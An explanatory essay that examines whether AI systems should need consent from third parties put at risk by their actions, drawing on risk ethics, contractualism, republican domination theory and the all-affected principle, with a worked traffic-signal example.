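# Requiring consent from affected parties before AI takes consequential actions

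## The proposal and how it differs from an operator's approval

Affected-party consent is the idea that an AI system should get people's agreement before taking an action that could seriously harm them. Currently, permission comes from the company that runs the system or the person who gave it the task, and often neither is at risk of harm. The idea borrows from medical ethics, where a patient must agree before a surgeon operates. There are several versions, and what the people who build and run AI would have to do differs greatly between them.

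In *Consent as a Foundation for Responsible Autonomy* (2022), Munindar Singh, a computer scientist at North Carolina State University, describes a software assistant that shares pictures for its user, Alice. It is about to post one of Alice with her friends. Alice is happy with this, but her friends, who will be just as visible, have not agreed. Singh argues that the assistant should get their agreement first, and he generalizes that, ideally, "any party affected adversely, or potentially so, must consent".

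The words "or potentially so" include everyone an action might harm, which for a car or a power grid means many people. "Ideally" also matters, because Singh was setting an agenda for researchers and complained that work on AI invoked consent without any way to represent it or reason about it.

### Who authorizes an AI action now

Three parties can authorize what an AI system does. The developer trains the model and sets the outer limits of its behavior. The *operator* is the company or other organization that deploys the system and decides what it may do, and the *user* is the person who gives it a task. One firm may fill all three roles.

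Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave, lists these three as Claude's "principals", the parties Claude acts for. Everyone else is a "non-principal". Claude is supposed to care about their wellbeing, and to be honest and considerate toward the other side in a negotiation, but not to represent that side's interests.

The chain of command in OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) is similar. Instructions from OpenAI outrank those from "developers" (customers who build products on its models, called operators here), and developers' instructions outrank users'. Before a long task, the assistant and the user agree on a scope, which covers the time, money and data the assistant may use and when it must stop and ask. People outside the conversation get some protection. Rules that no customer can override forbid help with grave harms, and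 the assistant should prefer methods that disrupt non-users as little as possible.

Outsiders have no standing to refuse. Attackers hide commands in emails and web pages, so by default the text an assistant finds there carries no authority. A friend's written objection to the photo would therefore count as information at most. The assistant also could not ask the friends on its own initiative. In OpenAI's example, a user is having trouble with a peer, and the assistant may offer advice but may never message the peer unprompted.

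OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) argues that if the company's models chose which instructions to obey based on OpenAI's own view of what is good for society, OpenAI would become a judge of morality on a very broad scale. That is a fair reason to keep the company's opinions from overriding the user's. It is a weaker reason to disregard the refusal of the friends in the photo, because that refusal is not OpenAI's opinion.

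In the law that governs human agents, outsiders also have no part in the consent that creates the agency relationship. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) starts from the standard American definition, in which one person (the principal) and another (the agent) agree that the agent will act on the principal's behalf, and the third parties are whoever the agent then deals with. Desai and Riedl treat these rules as a list of harms to design against, and do not want to apply them directly to software.

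Approval can be quite strict and still involve only the user. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a platform on which AI agents run scientific computing jobs. By default, an agent may read logs and work freely inside the user's own project, but it must show the user the proposed action and get approval before it writes anywhere else or submits a job. It asks before submitting a job even if the user has turned off confirmation for routine commands. This protects the user from the agent, but if a job put somebody else at risk, the user's approval would still be the only one required.

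It is easy to find ordinary uses of AI agents in which one person approves an action and a mistake harms someone else. Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, give the examples of a booking agent that cancels another passenger's travel and a coding agent that alters a colleague's work. The operator may have a complete technical log of the cancellation while the passenger has received no notice and has no way to get the booking corrected. *Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* (2026), about an agent that people connect to their own accounts, uses the term "asymmetric consent" for a related case. One employee links the agent to a shared workspace, and the agent can then combine the messages and schedules of colleagues who never agreed to that.

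Sometimes the authorizer shares the danger. Brian Patrick Green, an ethicist at Santa Clara University, observes in TDWI's *Should AI Require Societal Informed Consent?* (2023) that a self-driving car is perhaps most likely to kill its owner. But the owner, unlike the pedestrian, at least signed something. The present arrangement doesn't require a developer, operator or user to bear any part of a risk as a condition of authorizing it.

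### What consent adds to approval

An *affected party* is a person or group whose interests an AI action puts at risk, whether or not they use the system. *Risk imposition* means exposing someone to a chance of harm, even if no harm follows, as when the car misses the pedestrian by a meter. A *consequential action* is an AI action that could cause others serious or hard-to-reverse harm. Posting Alice's photo probably doesn't qualify in most cases, since she can take it down, though copies may survive. Canceling a ticket that the airline will not reissue may qualify.

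*Consent* is a free and informed agreement that makes permissible an act that would otherwise wrong the person who agrees. To adapt an example of Singh's, the owner's consent is the difference between borrowing a bicycle and stealing it. An operator's approval settles what the system may do in the operator's name, and it may settle who answers for the result. But it cannot waive a claim that belongs to someone else, just as a neighbor cannot lend out the owner's bicycle. The argument for requiring consent depends on the harder question of whether exposing people to a mere risk wrongs them, since otherwise they would have no claim to waive.

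### From notice to a veto

Much of what people call consent in discussions of AI is something weaker. The usual measure is the "ladder of citizen participation", which the planning scholar Sherry Arnstein drew up in 1969. Its eight rungs run from manipulation at the bottom to citizen control at the top. Informing and consultation are in between, and Arnstein classed both as tokenism. *Position: The Right to AI* (Mushkani, Berard and colleagues, 2025) applies the ladder to AI and reports that current practice leaves people on the informing or consultation rungs at best. For a single AI action, the ladder reduces to four steps.

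The lowest level is notice, which European law already requires in some cases. *Foundations for Risk Assessment of AI in Protecting Fundamental Rights* (2025) explains that the EU's AI Act requires organizations to inform workers and their representatives before deploying certain AI systems at work. The Act also entitles people to know when they are interacting with an AI system. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) argues that, with agents, the duty to disclose this extends beyond the user to people who receive an agent's email or whose accounts an agent changes, but concedes that finding and notifying all of them is hard. Notice alone does not give a worker who objects any power to stop the deployment.

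*Consultation* means asking people for their views without being bound by the answer. It can improve a plan a good deal, because the people affected know things that the planners do not. It can also become what critics call "participation-washing", in which an organization invites people to take part but gives them no power over the decision.

A right to challenge goes further, because someone must review the action and perhaps repair it. Public descriptions of AI agents rarely include one. Shi and DiFranzo examined 63 public documents about systems that act for users, 46 of them research papers. Thirty clearly showed effects on third parties. One clearly showed a way for a person to contest an action, and it was a general design proposal with no running agent behind it. The sample was not random, one person did most of the coding, and companies may have complaint procedures they do not publish.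 Even a working right to challenge would fall short of consent, because the challenge usually comes after the act and the reviewer makes the decision.

Only a *veto*, the power to stop an action by refusing, binds the operator to the affected party's answer. But a veto alone is not quite consent, because someone who never heard of the plan, and so never objected, has not agreed to it. A consent requirement therefore also needs a rule that the action does not go ahead until the person says yes.

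Consent is more complicated when an action affects a group. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues, 2026) studies how to combine many individual answers into one collective answer. The simplest method is a *threshold rule*, which authorizes an action if at least a set share α of the affected parties approves it. Everyone has a veto when α = 1. With any lower share, some people may be exposed to a risk they voted against, and they can be said to have consented only if the group can consent for them.

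### When the question would come

The proposals differ most on when someone should ask for consent. Singh would have the assistant ask before each act, so it would check with the friends before posting. In *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI*, Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues (2026) report on a workshop in Valencia where 30 experts asked whose consent governs an agent's effects on bystanders, but left the question open. They warn that requests at every step would lead people to click without reading, as cookie banners have. They suggest that agents ask rarely, for instance when they depart from what is expected, though that advice concerns the user's consent. Shi and DiFranzo would also concentrate checks on actions that are hard to undo or affect people other than the user, but they would allow the user or an institution to do the checking.

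A second version moves the request for consent to the point when an AI system is introduced into a place or workplace. Mushkani and colleagues propose a "Right to AI", under which communities would help to set a system's objectives and decide which risks are acceptable, through bodies such as local AI councils. Data & Society (2023), a research institute, defines public participation in AI to include decision-making power for the people a system is most likely to affect. DemocracyNext, which promotes citizens' assemblies, uses the term "social license" for a community's informal consent. In *Impacted Stakeholder Participation in AI and Data Governance*, Kaminski and Malgieri make a legal case for working at the community level, since AI harms neighborhoods and communities as well as individuals. *Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* similarly calls for consent in shared workspaces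 to reflect the effect on the whole group rather than one person's decision to switch the agent on.

Few of these writers explicitly ask for a veto. Most rely on some form of the *all-affected principle*, which holds that everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it. That say may be one vote among thousands, or a seat on a council that is overruled. The closest legal parallel to a veto is *free, prior and informed consent*, the standard in Indigenous rights law for agreement to projects that affect a people's lands or resources.

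The last version requires consent before a company develops or releases a very powerful model, which may affect everybody. The Institute for Human Rights and Business objects in *AI backlash is brewing* that a handful of people in a few companies control such systems, while the people whose lives the systems change often neither know about the decision nor take part in it. Green, writing for TDWI, borrows the phrase "societal informed consent" from engineering ethics. He accepts that nobody can send a detailed form to every American, so he looks to elected government to answer on the public's behalf. Individuals would then be unable to refuse for themselves, as each of Alice's friends could have done.

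### A district's traffic signals

An invented case helps compare these rules. A city wants an AI system to run the traffic signals in a district of 10,000 people. The system would save 9,900 of them time worth 50 dollars a year each. The other 100 live on one street where accidents would become more likely, and each of them puts their net loss at 400 dollars a year. The gains would total 495,000 dollars a year and the losses 40,000, so the district as a whole would be 455,000 dollars a year better off.

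In this example, the city is the operator and there is no particular user. The official who approves the system may not live near the affected street. A notice requirement would mean that residents get a letter, and a consultation requirement would mean that the city holds a public meeting. A right to challenge would let a resident demand a review after the signals had changed, by which time there might have been an accident.

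If all 10,000 people vote according to their own gain or loss, 99 percent say yes, and the system passes under any threshold up to that figure. If only the street's residents vote, nobody says yes. Dong and colleagues also define a rule meant to protect minorities, but it would do little for a group this small. Under it, a group that makes up a share *s* of the voters can block an option if all its members disapprove of it and all prefer a share greater than 1 − *s* of the available options to it. The street's residents make up 1 percent of the voters, so they would all have to prefer more than 99 percent of the city's signal plans to this one, which is possible only if the city is considering more than 100 plans.

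Individual vetoes would let any one resident stop the system. A resident who would be content with 400 dollars a year might refuse until the city offered 4,000. This is called *holdout*, which means refusing, or threatening to refuse, in order to get more than enough to cover the harm. The city might prefer to deal with a single residents' association, but that risks *capture*, in which the people a consent process should check, or a few of the people it should protect, gain control of it. Or the law might adopt a *liability rule*, which would let the city switch the system on without the residents' consent as long as it paid each of them for the harm.

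## The argument that imposing risk requires consent

When the city switches its signals over, nobody on the affected street has suffered anything yet, and with luck nobody ever will. So it isn't obvious that the residents have a claim that only they can waive. The argument that they do has four premises:

1. Anyone who exposes another person to a serious risk owes that person a justification.
2. The person's consent supplies the justification, and without it the exposure presumptively wrongs them.
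3. Nobody else can waive the person's claim, so an operator's approval does not remove the wrong.
4. Some AI actions expose people to serious risks.

If all four premises are true, those AI actions presumptively wrong the people they endanger unless those people have agreed. "Presumptively" allows exceptions, such as emergencies with no time to ask. The second premise is the most contested because it turns a duty to have a good reason for imposing a risk into a duty to get permission.

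### Whether a mere risk can wrong anyone

Two examples come up often in this debate. In one, a friend plays Russian roulette on you while you sleep, the gun does not fire, and you never find out. In the other, a drunk driver speeds past and misses you. Most people think both wronged you, even though you came to no harm.

In *Risk and Rights*, Steigleder (2012) presents a serious objection from the legal philosopher Stephen Perry. Suppose that a quarter of the men who breathe a certain dose of a toxin at work will develop a severe lung disease. Perry argues that the 25 percent figure describes the group, not the risk to each worker. Each man either has the bodily traits that let the toxin cause the disease or lacks them, and someone who knew enough could tell which. On his view, we talk of risk because we lack this knowledge, so the risk cannot be a further harm on top of the disease. Claire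 Finkelstein disagrees and counts "risk-harm" separately from the harm of the outcome.

The first premise holds either way. Even Perry thinks that imposing a risk can infringe a right, because people who have an interest in staying unharmed also have an interest in keeping that interest secure. Not knowing which workers will fall ill doesn't excuse an employer who exposes them anyway, because the employer is risking the health of all of them.

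*Dominating Risk Impositions* (Maheshwari and Nyholm, 2022) compares four accounts of what is wrong with imposing a risk, if the wrong isn't a harm. Aaron James holds that people have a basic interest in controlling their own exposure to risk. For Rahul Kumar, a drunk driver endangers your life and violates an expectation you are entitled to have, that drivers will keep the danger within acceptable limits. John Oberdiek compares imposing a risk to laying death traps in someone's path, which leaves the person fewer safe ways to go. Maria Paola Ferretti also focuses on the options a risk removes, but she treats their loss as a loss of freedom in the ordinary sense of being able to do fewer things.

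On all four accounts, the driver has something to justify, but not all of them imply that the driver must ask permission. If James is right, asking is an obvious remedy because it gives back some control. On Kumar's account, a sober and careful driver has already met your expectations and needs nobody's permission. The first premise is therefore fairly secure, but the second needs a separate argument.

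### The paralysis problem

Requiring consent is a problem because almost everything people do puts somebody at some risk. The encyclopedia entry *Risk Ethics* compares a driver who has a 1 in 10 chance of running over a pedestrian with one whose chance is 1 in a billion. The first driver should obviously stay off the road, but if the second must too, nobody can drive. Giving every exposed person a veto would also block factories that a society needs but whose emissions may disturb the neighbors. A few refusals could create what the entry calls "a society of stalemates". Philosophers call this the paralysis problem, and Singh's version of the consent requirement faces it because he would require consent from everyone an action might adversely affect.

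Sometimes vetoes rule out every option. Thoma (2022), in *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, describes a self-driving car approaching a person who is stumbling at the side of the road. If the car stays in its lane, there is a 0.3 percent chance that it will kill that person. If it changes lanes, there is a 0.1 percent chance of a crash that kills two people in a car approaching from behind. Thoma uses the case to discuss attitudes to risk, but it also raises a problem for requiring consent. If each of these three people has a veto, the car may have no permissible option, even though it must either stay in its lane or change lanes.

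One could escape paralysis by adding up everyone's gains and losses. *Risk Ethics* calls this the collectivist principle, under which a risk is acceptable if a benefit outweighs it, whoever gets the benefit. The individualist principle requires that the benefit go to the person exposed to the risk. The city's traffic signals easily pass the collectivist test but fail the individualist test for people on the affected street.

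Neither principle is acceptable at its extreme. The individualist principle would let 100 people block an improvement for 9,900 others, even if the city offered a good reason. The collectivist principle lets the city ignore the 100 as long as the overall result is good, which in effect gives up the first premise. Most replies to the paralysis problem take a position between the two.

### Cutoffs and payments

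The simplest reply is that people have a right only against risks above some cutoff, say one in a million, so smaller risks don't require consent. In 1974, Robert Nozick raised the problem of where to set the cutoff, asking how slight a chance of violating someone's rights is enough to violate them. *Risk Ethics* reports no credible way of deriving a figure.

A single probability cutoff would also treat very different acts alike. Playing Russian roulette on a sleeping person with a two-million-chamber revolver falls below the cutoff, yet the sleeper still has a complaint. Nozick answered that Russian roulette is useless, whereas driving is an ordinary and important part of people's lives. That is sensible, but it makes permissibility depend on the activity's value instead of the probability of harm.

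Small risks also add up. If a thousand AI systems each expose the same person to a 1 in 2 million chance of serious injury in a year, each risk is below the cutoff, but the combined chance is about 1 in 2,000. A regulator may still want a cutoff because it is easy to apply. The regulator would have to choose it on practical grounds, since no particular cutoff follows from the right itself.

Another reply would let people impose risks if they pay compensation. Endörfer (2025) notes in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* that Nozick and later David McCarthy made such proposals. The right against risk would then no longer be absolute. Someone could override it for a good enough reason, but would owe compensation.

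Payment cannot make up for a death, and its other problems depend on whether it is owed for exposure to risk or only for injuries. If drivers had to pay for exposure, each would owe a fraction of a cent to everybody they passed, and working out these debts would stop traffic about as effectively as a veto. If people had to pay only for injuries, the friend with the revolver would owe nothing because the gun did not fire, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the exposure infringed a right.

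### Risk as a fair exchange

Sven Ove Hansson, a Swedish philosopher of risk, argues that people have a right not to face risks that others impose, but that this right can be overridden. Exposing a person to a risk is acceptable if it is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. Driving is a clear example, because each driver endangers the others and gets to use the roads in return, so drivers don't need consent from everyone they put at risk.

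This reply explains many everyday cases. Under it, an operator must leave the people at risk better off on balance, which is a stricter test than whether total benefits exceed total harms. A company could not justify a robotaxi to a pedestrian by citing the passengers' convenience, but it could cite safer streets if the streets were in fact safer.

Whether Hansson's condition is met can depend on where the "system" begins and ends. Taken alone, the traffic scheme costs each resident of the affected street 400 dollars a year. If the city also introduced similar schemes in nine other districts that these residents travel through, and each scheme saved each resident 50 dollars a year, they would each be 50 dollars a year better off overall. The condition could therefore fail for the single scheme but hold for all ten together, and an operator who chooses the boundary will be tempted to draw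 it broadly. Someone also has to judge what counts as an advantage. A resident might care more about a child's safety than about any amount of time saved in traffic, and a consent requirement would let the resident make that judgment.

Steigleder gives more weight to the person who acts. Everyone has a right not to face risks of relevant harm without sufficient reason, but also a right, within limits, to do things that impose risks. A general ban on some kinds of risk would restrict people's freedom too much. Other kinds would do too much damage to people's well-being if they were generally permitted, so anyone who imposes them needs a sufficient reason. On this view, a universal veto is wrong because it leaves out the rights of people who impose risks, such as drivers.

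It is less clear how much of that freedom an AI system's operator can claim. Driving to work is part of running one's own life. A company has a commercial interest in running a fleet of vehicles, and its customers want to get around, but limiting the fleet need not restrict anyone's life very much. It may therefore be more reasonable to require some operators to get consent than to require it of an individual driver, even when both impose the same risk.

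### What nobody could reasonably reject

T. M. Scanlon's contractualism offers a way to justify a risk to each person without giving each person a veto. As Endörfer describes the test, an act is wrong if every set of rules that nobody could reasonably reject would forbid it. People may object only on their own behalf, so a million small complaints do not add up to a large one. A person cannot reasonably reject a rule for burdening them if every alternative would burden somebody else much more.

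Endörfer illustrates this with a choice between killing one man, Bob, and letting ten million people suffer slight discomfort. Bob has a stronger complaint against being killed than any one of the ten million has against slight discomfort, so it is wrong to kill him, however many people would feel better.

In the traffic signal case, the test favors the street's residents if dollars are a rough measure of burden. A resident who loses 400 dollars a year has a stronger objection than any motorist who would miss out on 50, however many motorists there are. But the city could pay each resident 400 dollars a year at a cost of about four dollars to each person who gains. A resident who then held out for 4,000 would be rejecting the scheme unreasonably, so the test would not support that demand.

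Risk makes the test harder to apply because the result depends on when we compare the complaints. Endörfer's main example is air travel. Planes occasionally drop debris, and ten million people who never fly each have a one in a million lifetime chance of being badly hurt by it. One of them, an Amish farmer named Jeb, loses his left arm.

*Ex ante* contractualists, among them Johann Frick and Kumar, compare complaints before anyone knows who will be hit. Jeb then faces only a tiny risk, which weighs less than the certain loss to a traveler who could never fly, so flying is permissible. *Ex post* contractualists compare complaints as they will stand afterward. Somebody will almost certainly have lost an arm or worse, and that person's complaint outweighs any traveler's. Unless the ex post view adds some further principle, it implies that flying is wrong, along with much of ordinary life. Elizabeth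 Ashford and others regard this version of the paralysis problem as a decisive objection to the view.

Endörfer thinks that compensation helps defend the ex post view and reveals a problem for the ex ante view. If 500,000 dollars would fully make up for an injury like Jeb's, the airlines could pay that sum to each victim, or pay everyone at risk 50 cents in advance and nothing later. With ten expected victims, either plan costs five million dollars. Someone who doesn't yet know who will be injured, and who cares only about the average payout, has no reason to prefer one plan to the other. If the advance payment rose to a dollar, that person would prefer it. Ex ante contractualists would then have to tell Jeb that he was owed nothing beyond the dollar he had already received.

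Endörfer rightly calls this conclusion callous. Ex ante contractualists might answer that we have a general duty to help injured people. But if the help is worth close to $500,000, the ex post view would permit flying too, and the ex ante view loses its main attraction. If the help is only an ambulance, Jeb is still much worse off than he needed to be. In *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, Rüger also argues against the view, on the different grounds that it has consequences contractualists would find very hard to accept.

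Endörfer's version of the ex post view applies only to foreseeable harm. He counts a harm as foreseeable once *n* people each face a risk of about 1 in *n*, and he equates this with near certainty that somebody will suffer it. But if the risks are independent, the chance that somebody will suffer the harm is only about 63 percent. That chance is above 99.99 percent if ten million people each face a one-in-a-million risk. Air travel clearly qualifies under either standard, but whether a small AI trial does could depend on which one he means.

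Neither version of the test involves asking Jeb. Scanlon considers the reasons that people in a given position normally have, which may differ from the reasons an actual farmer would give. Such hypothetical agreement may be a good standard for judging a risk. But it weakens the second premise, because consent becomes one of several ways to justify a risk. An operator could also justify it by keeping the danger low and compensating the victims properly.

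### Being at someone else's mercy

None of these replies fully answers the complaint that nobody asked the people put at risk. In December 2018, some residents of Chandler, Arizona, were slashing the tires of Google's self-driving cars and throwing rocks at them. One of the cars had nearly hit a ten-year-old boy. His father said he did not want to be the company's "real-world mistake", and his mother objected that nobody had asked the family whether it wanted to be part of a test. A lower risk of accidents or an insurance policy would have addressed the father's worry more than the mother's objection.

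Maheshwari and Nyholm explain her complaint with an idea from republican political theory, which concerns freedom from other people's power. A slave whose kind master lets him do as he likes is still unfree, because the master could change his mind at any time. Republicans call this *domination*. In Philip Pettit's version, which Maheshwari and Nyholm use, one person or group dominates another when it can interfere at will and with impunity. The companies testing cars in Arizona had moved there from states such as California to avoid stricter rules. No law required anyone to consult people living along the routes, whose safety depended on decisions that others made for commercial reasons.

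On this account, residents are wronged even if no accident happens. The account also explains why money alone may not right the wrong, since it gives them no more power to stop or change the next test.

Douglas, Lacey and Howard (2025) develop the robotaxi example by asking who decides about a risk, who benefits from it and who bears it. A passenger depends on the company but has chosen the ride, and the company is accountable to the passenger, so Douglas and colleagues do not consider the passenger dominated. Other road users bear a risk they did not choose. They have no way to stop the company except by campaigning to make robotaxis illegal, and within the limits of traffic law, the company's choices about how the cars drive are arbitrary from their point of view.

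This is perhaps the best argument for consent, because on this view, lacking a say is itself a wrong. But Douglas and colleagues propose laws that restrict the company and clear duties to reduce the risk and answer for what happens, rather than individual consent. They rely on Frank Lovett's definition, under which power is arbitrary to the extent that no effective and commonly known rules, procedures or goals constrain it. Good enough traffic law could then end the domination of pedestrians who never had a say in that law. Under Pettit's more demanding definition, power is arbitrary unless the people subject to it share control over it. This leads Maheshwari and Nyholm to suggest giving those at risk a role in the decision, though that is less than the power to block it.

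A veto can also create domination. If any one of the district's 10,000 people could stop the traffic scheme, the other 9,999 would depend on that person's goodwill. That person could refuse at will and without penalty, which fits Pettit's definition of domination. Someone who objects to being at another's mercy therefore has a reason to want checks on refusal as well as on the operator.

The argument does not escape the paralysis problem either. People who throw a frisbee in a park put strangers at slight risk without asking them, and every driver partly depends on the choices of other drivers. Maheshwari and Nyholm reply that such activities may involve a little domination, but that their benefits often outweigh it. In Chandler, they think, the benefits did not. That is plausible, but somebody must still weigh the wrong against the benefits. They would also add a condition to Hansson's criterion,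 so that a risk must involve no domination as well as work to the exposed person's advantage. Applied strictly, this condition would again forbid throwing a frisbee in a park, so it too has to allow for degrees of domination.

### Whether anyone else can waive the claim

The third premise has the fewest critics. An operator can't give up the residents' claim for them, just as a neighbor can't lend out someone else's bicycle. Oberdiek describes wrongly imposing a risk on someone as presuming to use an authority over their life that belongs to them.

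The exceptions depend on some special relationship. Douglas and colleagues accept that a decision-maker's power is not arbitrary if the exposed people have instructed the decision-maker to choose for them and can hold it to account. A patient might do this with a surgeon. An operator could in principle get such a mandate, but having customers does not give it a mandate from the people those customers endanger. Small children cannot give a mandate, so their parents usually decide for them, and we expect them to do so in the child's interest.

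An operator can also help without getting consent, by taking on part of the risk its tools create. Microsoft, for example, has promised to cover the legal costs of users of certain AI tools if what they create infringes copyright. This shifts some of the loss from users to Microsoft, which decided how the tools would work. But if a rule required the copyright owner's permission, Microsoft's promise to its users would not meet that requirement.

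The premise is true, then, and it shows that an operator's approval is not the affected party's consent, but it doesn't show that only consent could make the action permissible. Steigleder borrows Judith Thomson's distinction between infringing a right and violating it. Someone who uses another person's property to save a life infringes the owner's right but may do nothing wrong, even if the owner hasn't waived that right. Similarly, an AI system could be justified in diverting traffic to let an ambulance through, even if this put a few drivers at slightly greater risk. The operator would have to justify that risk by citing the emergency, since its own approval would add nothing to the justification.

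### One run and ten million runs

A single trip by a self-driving car usually imposes a very small risk, and whether that risk counts as serious depends on how many trips we consider together. An experimental self-driving car killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, in the first recorded pedestrian death of its kind. In October 2023, a Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco hit a pedestrian whom a human-driven car had already struck. But we can't tell much from one accident about how large the risk was beforehand.

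Thoma's *moral proxy problem* concerns this choice. An artificial agent makes decisions on behalf of a person, and it is often unclear which person. The car might stand in for its owner, who will rarely if ever face a dangerous moment on the road, or for the designer or regulator, who decides in advance what thousands of cars will do. Thoma calls these the low-level and high-level perspectives and shows that they can support different actions.

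In Thoma's lane-changing case, a human driver might reasonably stay in the lane to rule out killing two people, although changing lanes has the lower expected number of deaths (0.002 against 0.003). But if a designer must fix the same choice for 100,000 separate occasions, staying in the lane leads to 300 expected deaths and changing lanes to 200, with only about a 0.7 percent chance that changing lanes will kill more than 250. As a policy, the caution that seemed reasonable in one driver would result in about 100 more deaths. Thoma does not claim that the designer's perspective is always the right one. Adopting it would let companies and governments make decisions that individuals used to make, sometimes against those individuals' considered judgment.

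Considering all of a system's runs together also changes what people are asked to consent to. Suppose an AI system exposes one bystander to a one in a million risk of death each time it runs. Almost nobody would bother to refuse a single run. But if the system runs ten million times, its designer should expect ten deaths, and if the runs are independent, the chance of no deaths is about 1 in 22,000. Requests made separately before each run would never ask anyone to consent to the ten expected deaths, because only the decision to deploy the system involves a risk of that size.

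The expected number of deaths still does not settle how serious the risk is for any one person. That depends on how the runs are spread:

| People exposed | Runs per person | Risk of death for each | Expected deaths |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 10,000,000 | 1 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 10 |
| 100,000 | 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 10,000 | about 1 in 100 | 10 |

The four-premise argument can go wrong here without anyone noticing. The first premise concerns a serious risk to a particular person, but it is easy to defend the fourth by pointing to the total risk, which in the top row is serious even though nobody's own risk is. An ex ante contractualist would say that no individual in that row has much of a complaint. An ex post contractualist would say that ten people will have a very strong one, even though nobody can name them yet. The bottom row raises no such dispute, because each of the thousand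 people faces a 1 percent chance of being killed.

Software failures are also less likely to be independent than human drivers' mistakes, because ten million runs of one program may share a fault. The expected number of deaths could still be ten, but it might come from a 1 in 1,000 chance of a failure that kills 10,000 people. Most likely nothing would happen, so a long record without accidents would be weak evidence that the system was safe. People who wouldn't mind a one in a million risk of dying in an isolated accident might reasonably want a say about the same risk of dying in a shared disaster.

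## Who counts as an affected party, and with what weight

A consent rule needs a list of people to ask. For the traffic signals, the list could be the 100 residents of the affected street, all 10,000 people in the district, or everybody who ever drives through it. Elections raise a similar difficulty, which political theorists call the boundary problem. A vote can't decide who belongs in the electorate, because somebody must first decide who may cast that vote.

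### Affected by a decision, or subject to it

The all-affected principle is a very old answer to the question of who counts. *The All-Affected Principle*, the essay by political theorists Fung and Gray that opens their 2024 volume on the subject, traces it to a maxim in the emperor Justinian's law code that what touches everyone needs everyone's approval. The American political scientist Robert Dahl revived the principle in 1970. He thought it was very likely the best general principle of inclusion anyone would find, but he also listed its awkward results. The same neighbors may have similar stakes in schools and very different ones in zoning, so the electorate might have to change with every item on the agenda. People who pay more tax might deserve more votes. A Latin American friend of Dahl's had suggested, half seriously, that his people should take part in US elections because the results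 mattered so much to their country.

The rival *all-subjected principle* gives a say only to people under the authority of whoever makes the rule. *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* (Lagerspetz, 2015) cites Olympe de Gouges, a feminist of the French Revolution, who argued that if women had a right to mount the scaffold, they also had a right to enter the legislature.

This principle suits governments better than companies. The city's residents live under its traffic laws, so they would have a vote on the new signals. But a robotaxi company has no authority over a pedestrian, and a booking agent gives no orders to the passenger whose ticket it cancels. If only people under an authority deserve a say in its decisions, the pedestrian and the passenger can't claim one from the operator, and both must rely on the legislature that regulates the operator.

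The all-subjected principle is also broader than it looks. In *Subjection, Interaction, Power, and Domination* (2024), the first part of the same volume, Robert Goodin points out that states claim a right to prosecute foreigners who counterfeit their currency or plan terrorism from abroad. Many foreigners are therefore subject to those laws and, under the principle, should get a vote on them. In *Enfranchising all subjected*, Goodin and Arrhenius (2024) suggest treating the principle as a subset of the all-affected principle. In *Who Should Decide?*, Laura Valentini (2024) rejects both as general rules, observing that you may call the police to keep an intruder out of your apartment without first giving the intruder a vote.

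### A group that depends on the decision

Suppose the city must choose between two signal plans, one that would send more traffic down Elm Street and one that would send it down Oak Street. Only the street that gets the extra traffic suffers, so nobody can say which street the decision affects until the city has made it, and by then it is too late to ask its residents for consent. Goodin raised this problem in 2007. Surely both streets should have a say whichever plan the city picks, so the principle seems to require a vote for everyone a decision could possibly affect.

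But the city could also have spent the money on a clinic, or on flood relief abroad. Any dollar or hour could have gone to something else, so almost anybody might have gained from a different decision. Goodin accepted the conclusion that, ideally, nearly everyone on earth would get to vote on nearly every decision, wherever it was made. He admitted that this was impractical and hoped for institutions that would come close to it.

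Lagerspetz replies that people adopted the principle to draw boundaries, but on Goodin's reading there shouldn't be any. Read this way, the principle doesn't help us find a second-best boundary either. If humanity can't vote on the signals, it doesn't follow that the whole nation should, because the reasons against asking humanity may also apply to the nation.

Hultin Rosenberg (2020), in *The All-Affected Principle Reconsidered*, proposes a smaller group, limited to people affected by the foreseeable consequences of decisions that a state has the legal authority and capacity to make. The idea carries over to AI fairly well. A system that can only change the timing of signals can't build a clinic, so the people a clinic would treat don't count as affected parties. An agent with an email account and a credit card could foreseeably affect many more people, and each extra permission would add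 to the number who count. That seems right, and it would give operators a reason to keep permissions narrow.

The problem is also milder for consent than for voting. A vote chooses among options, so everyone with an interest in any of them seems to belong among the voters, while a request for consent concerns one proposed action. If the city proposes plan A, it must ask the residents of Elm Street, but it need not ask those of Oak Street unless it later proposes plan B. Some of the difficulty remains, because a refusal from Elm Street's residents may lead the city to propose B. An agent with an open-ended task might not choose an action until it is halfway through, so an operator who asks for consent at the start can't name the people at risk.

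*Secondary Stakeholders in AI* (2025) asks whether everyone is a stakeholder in a system that is open to the public. *Deciding how to respond* (2025), a framework for policymakers, has affected parties identify themselves by answering an open invitation, and excludes anyone who works for the system's developer. An open invitation suits a meeting, but it is a poor way to decide who gets a veto, because anybody could claim one and a resident who missed the notice would lose theirs. Murad Farzulla wants the list of affected parties to depend on expected exposure instead of complaints, and warns in *The Axiom of Consent* (2026) that people may be silent because their harm is delayed or because someone has suppressed it.

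### Suitors, applicants and essential interests

Critics often call the all-affected principle unworkable. Mark Warren (2024), who defends it, describes and answers three versions of this charge in *Equity, Social Justice, and the All-Affected Principle*. The first is that larger electorates have weaker ties and leave each voter with almost no influence. The second is that giving everyone affected a say would destroy other goods, such as the freedom to choose a spouse. The third takes Goodin's conclusion as proof that the principle is absurd.

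Warren replies that only essential interests count. These are people's interests in governing their own lives, alone and with others, and in developing their abilities, which requires things like food, shelter and education. Someone who can't get into a sold-out film, for example, has no claim. Each issue would have its own constituency, much as school districts and transportation authorities have theirs now, and one person could belong to several. Influence need not mean a vote, since people can also speak, organize, protest, sue or leave.

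This makes the principle workable by giving affected parties a weaker say. A parent-teacher association gives parents a voice, but no single parent can use it to close the school. Supporters of a consent rule can use Warren's short list of interests, but they can't rely on the other forms of influence, such as protest, because these don't give anyone a right to refuse.

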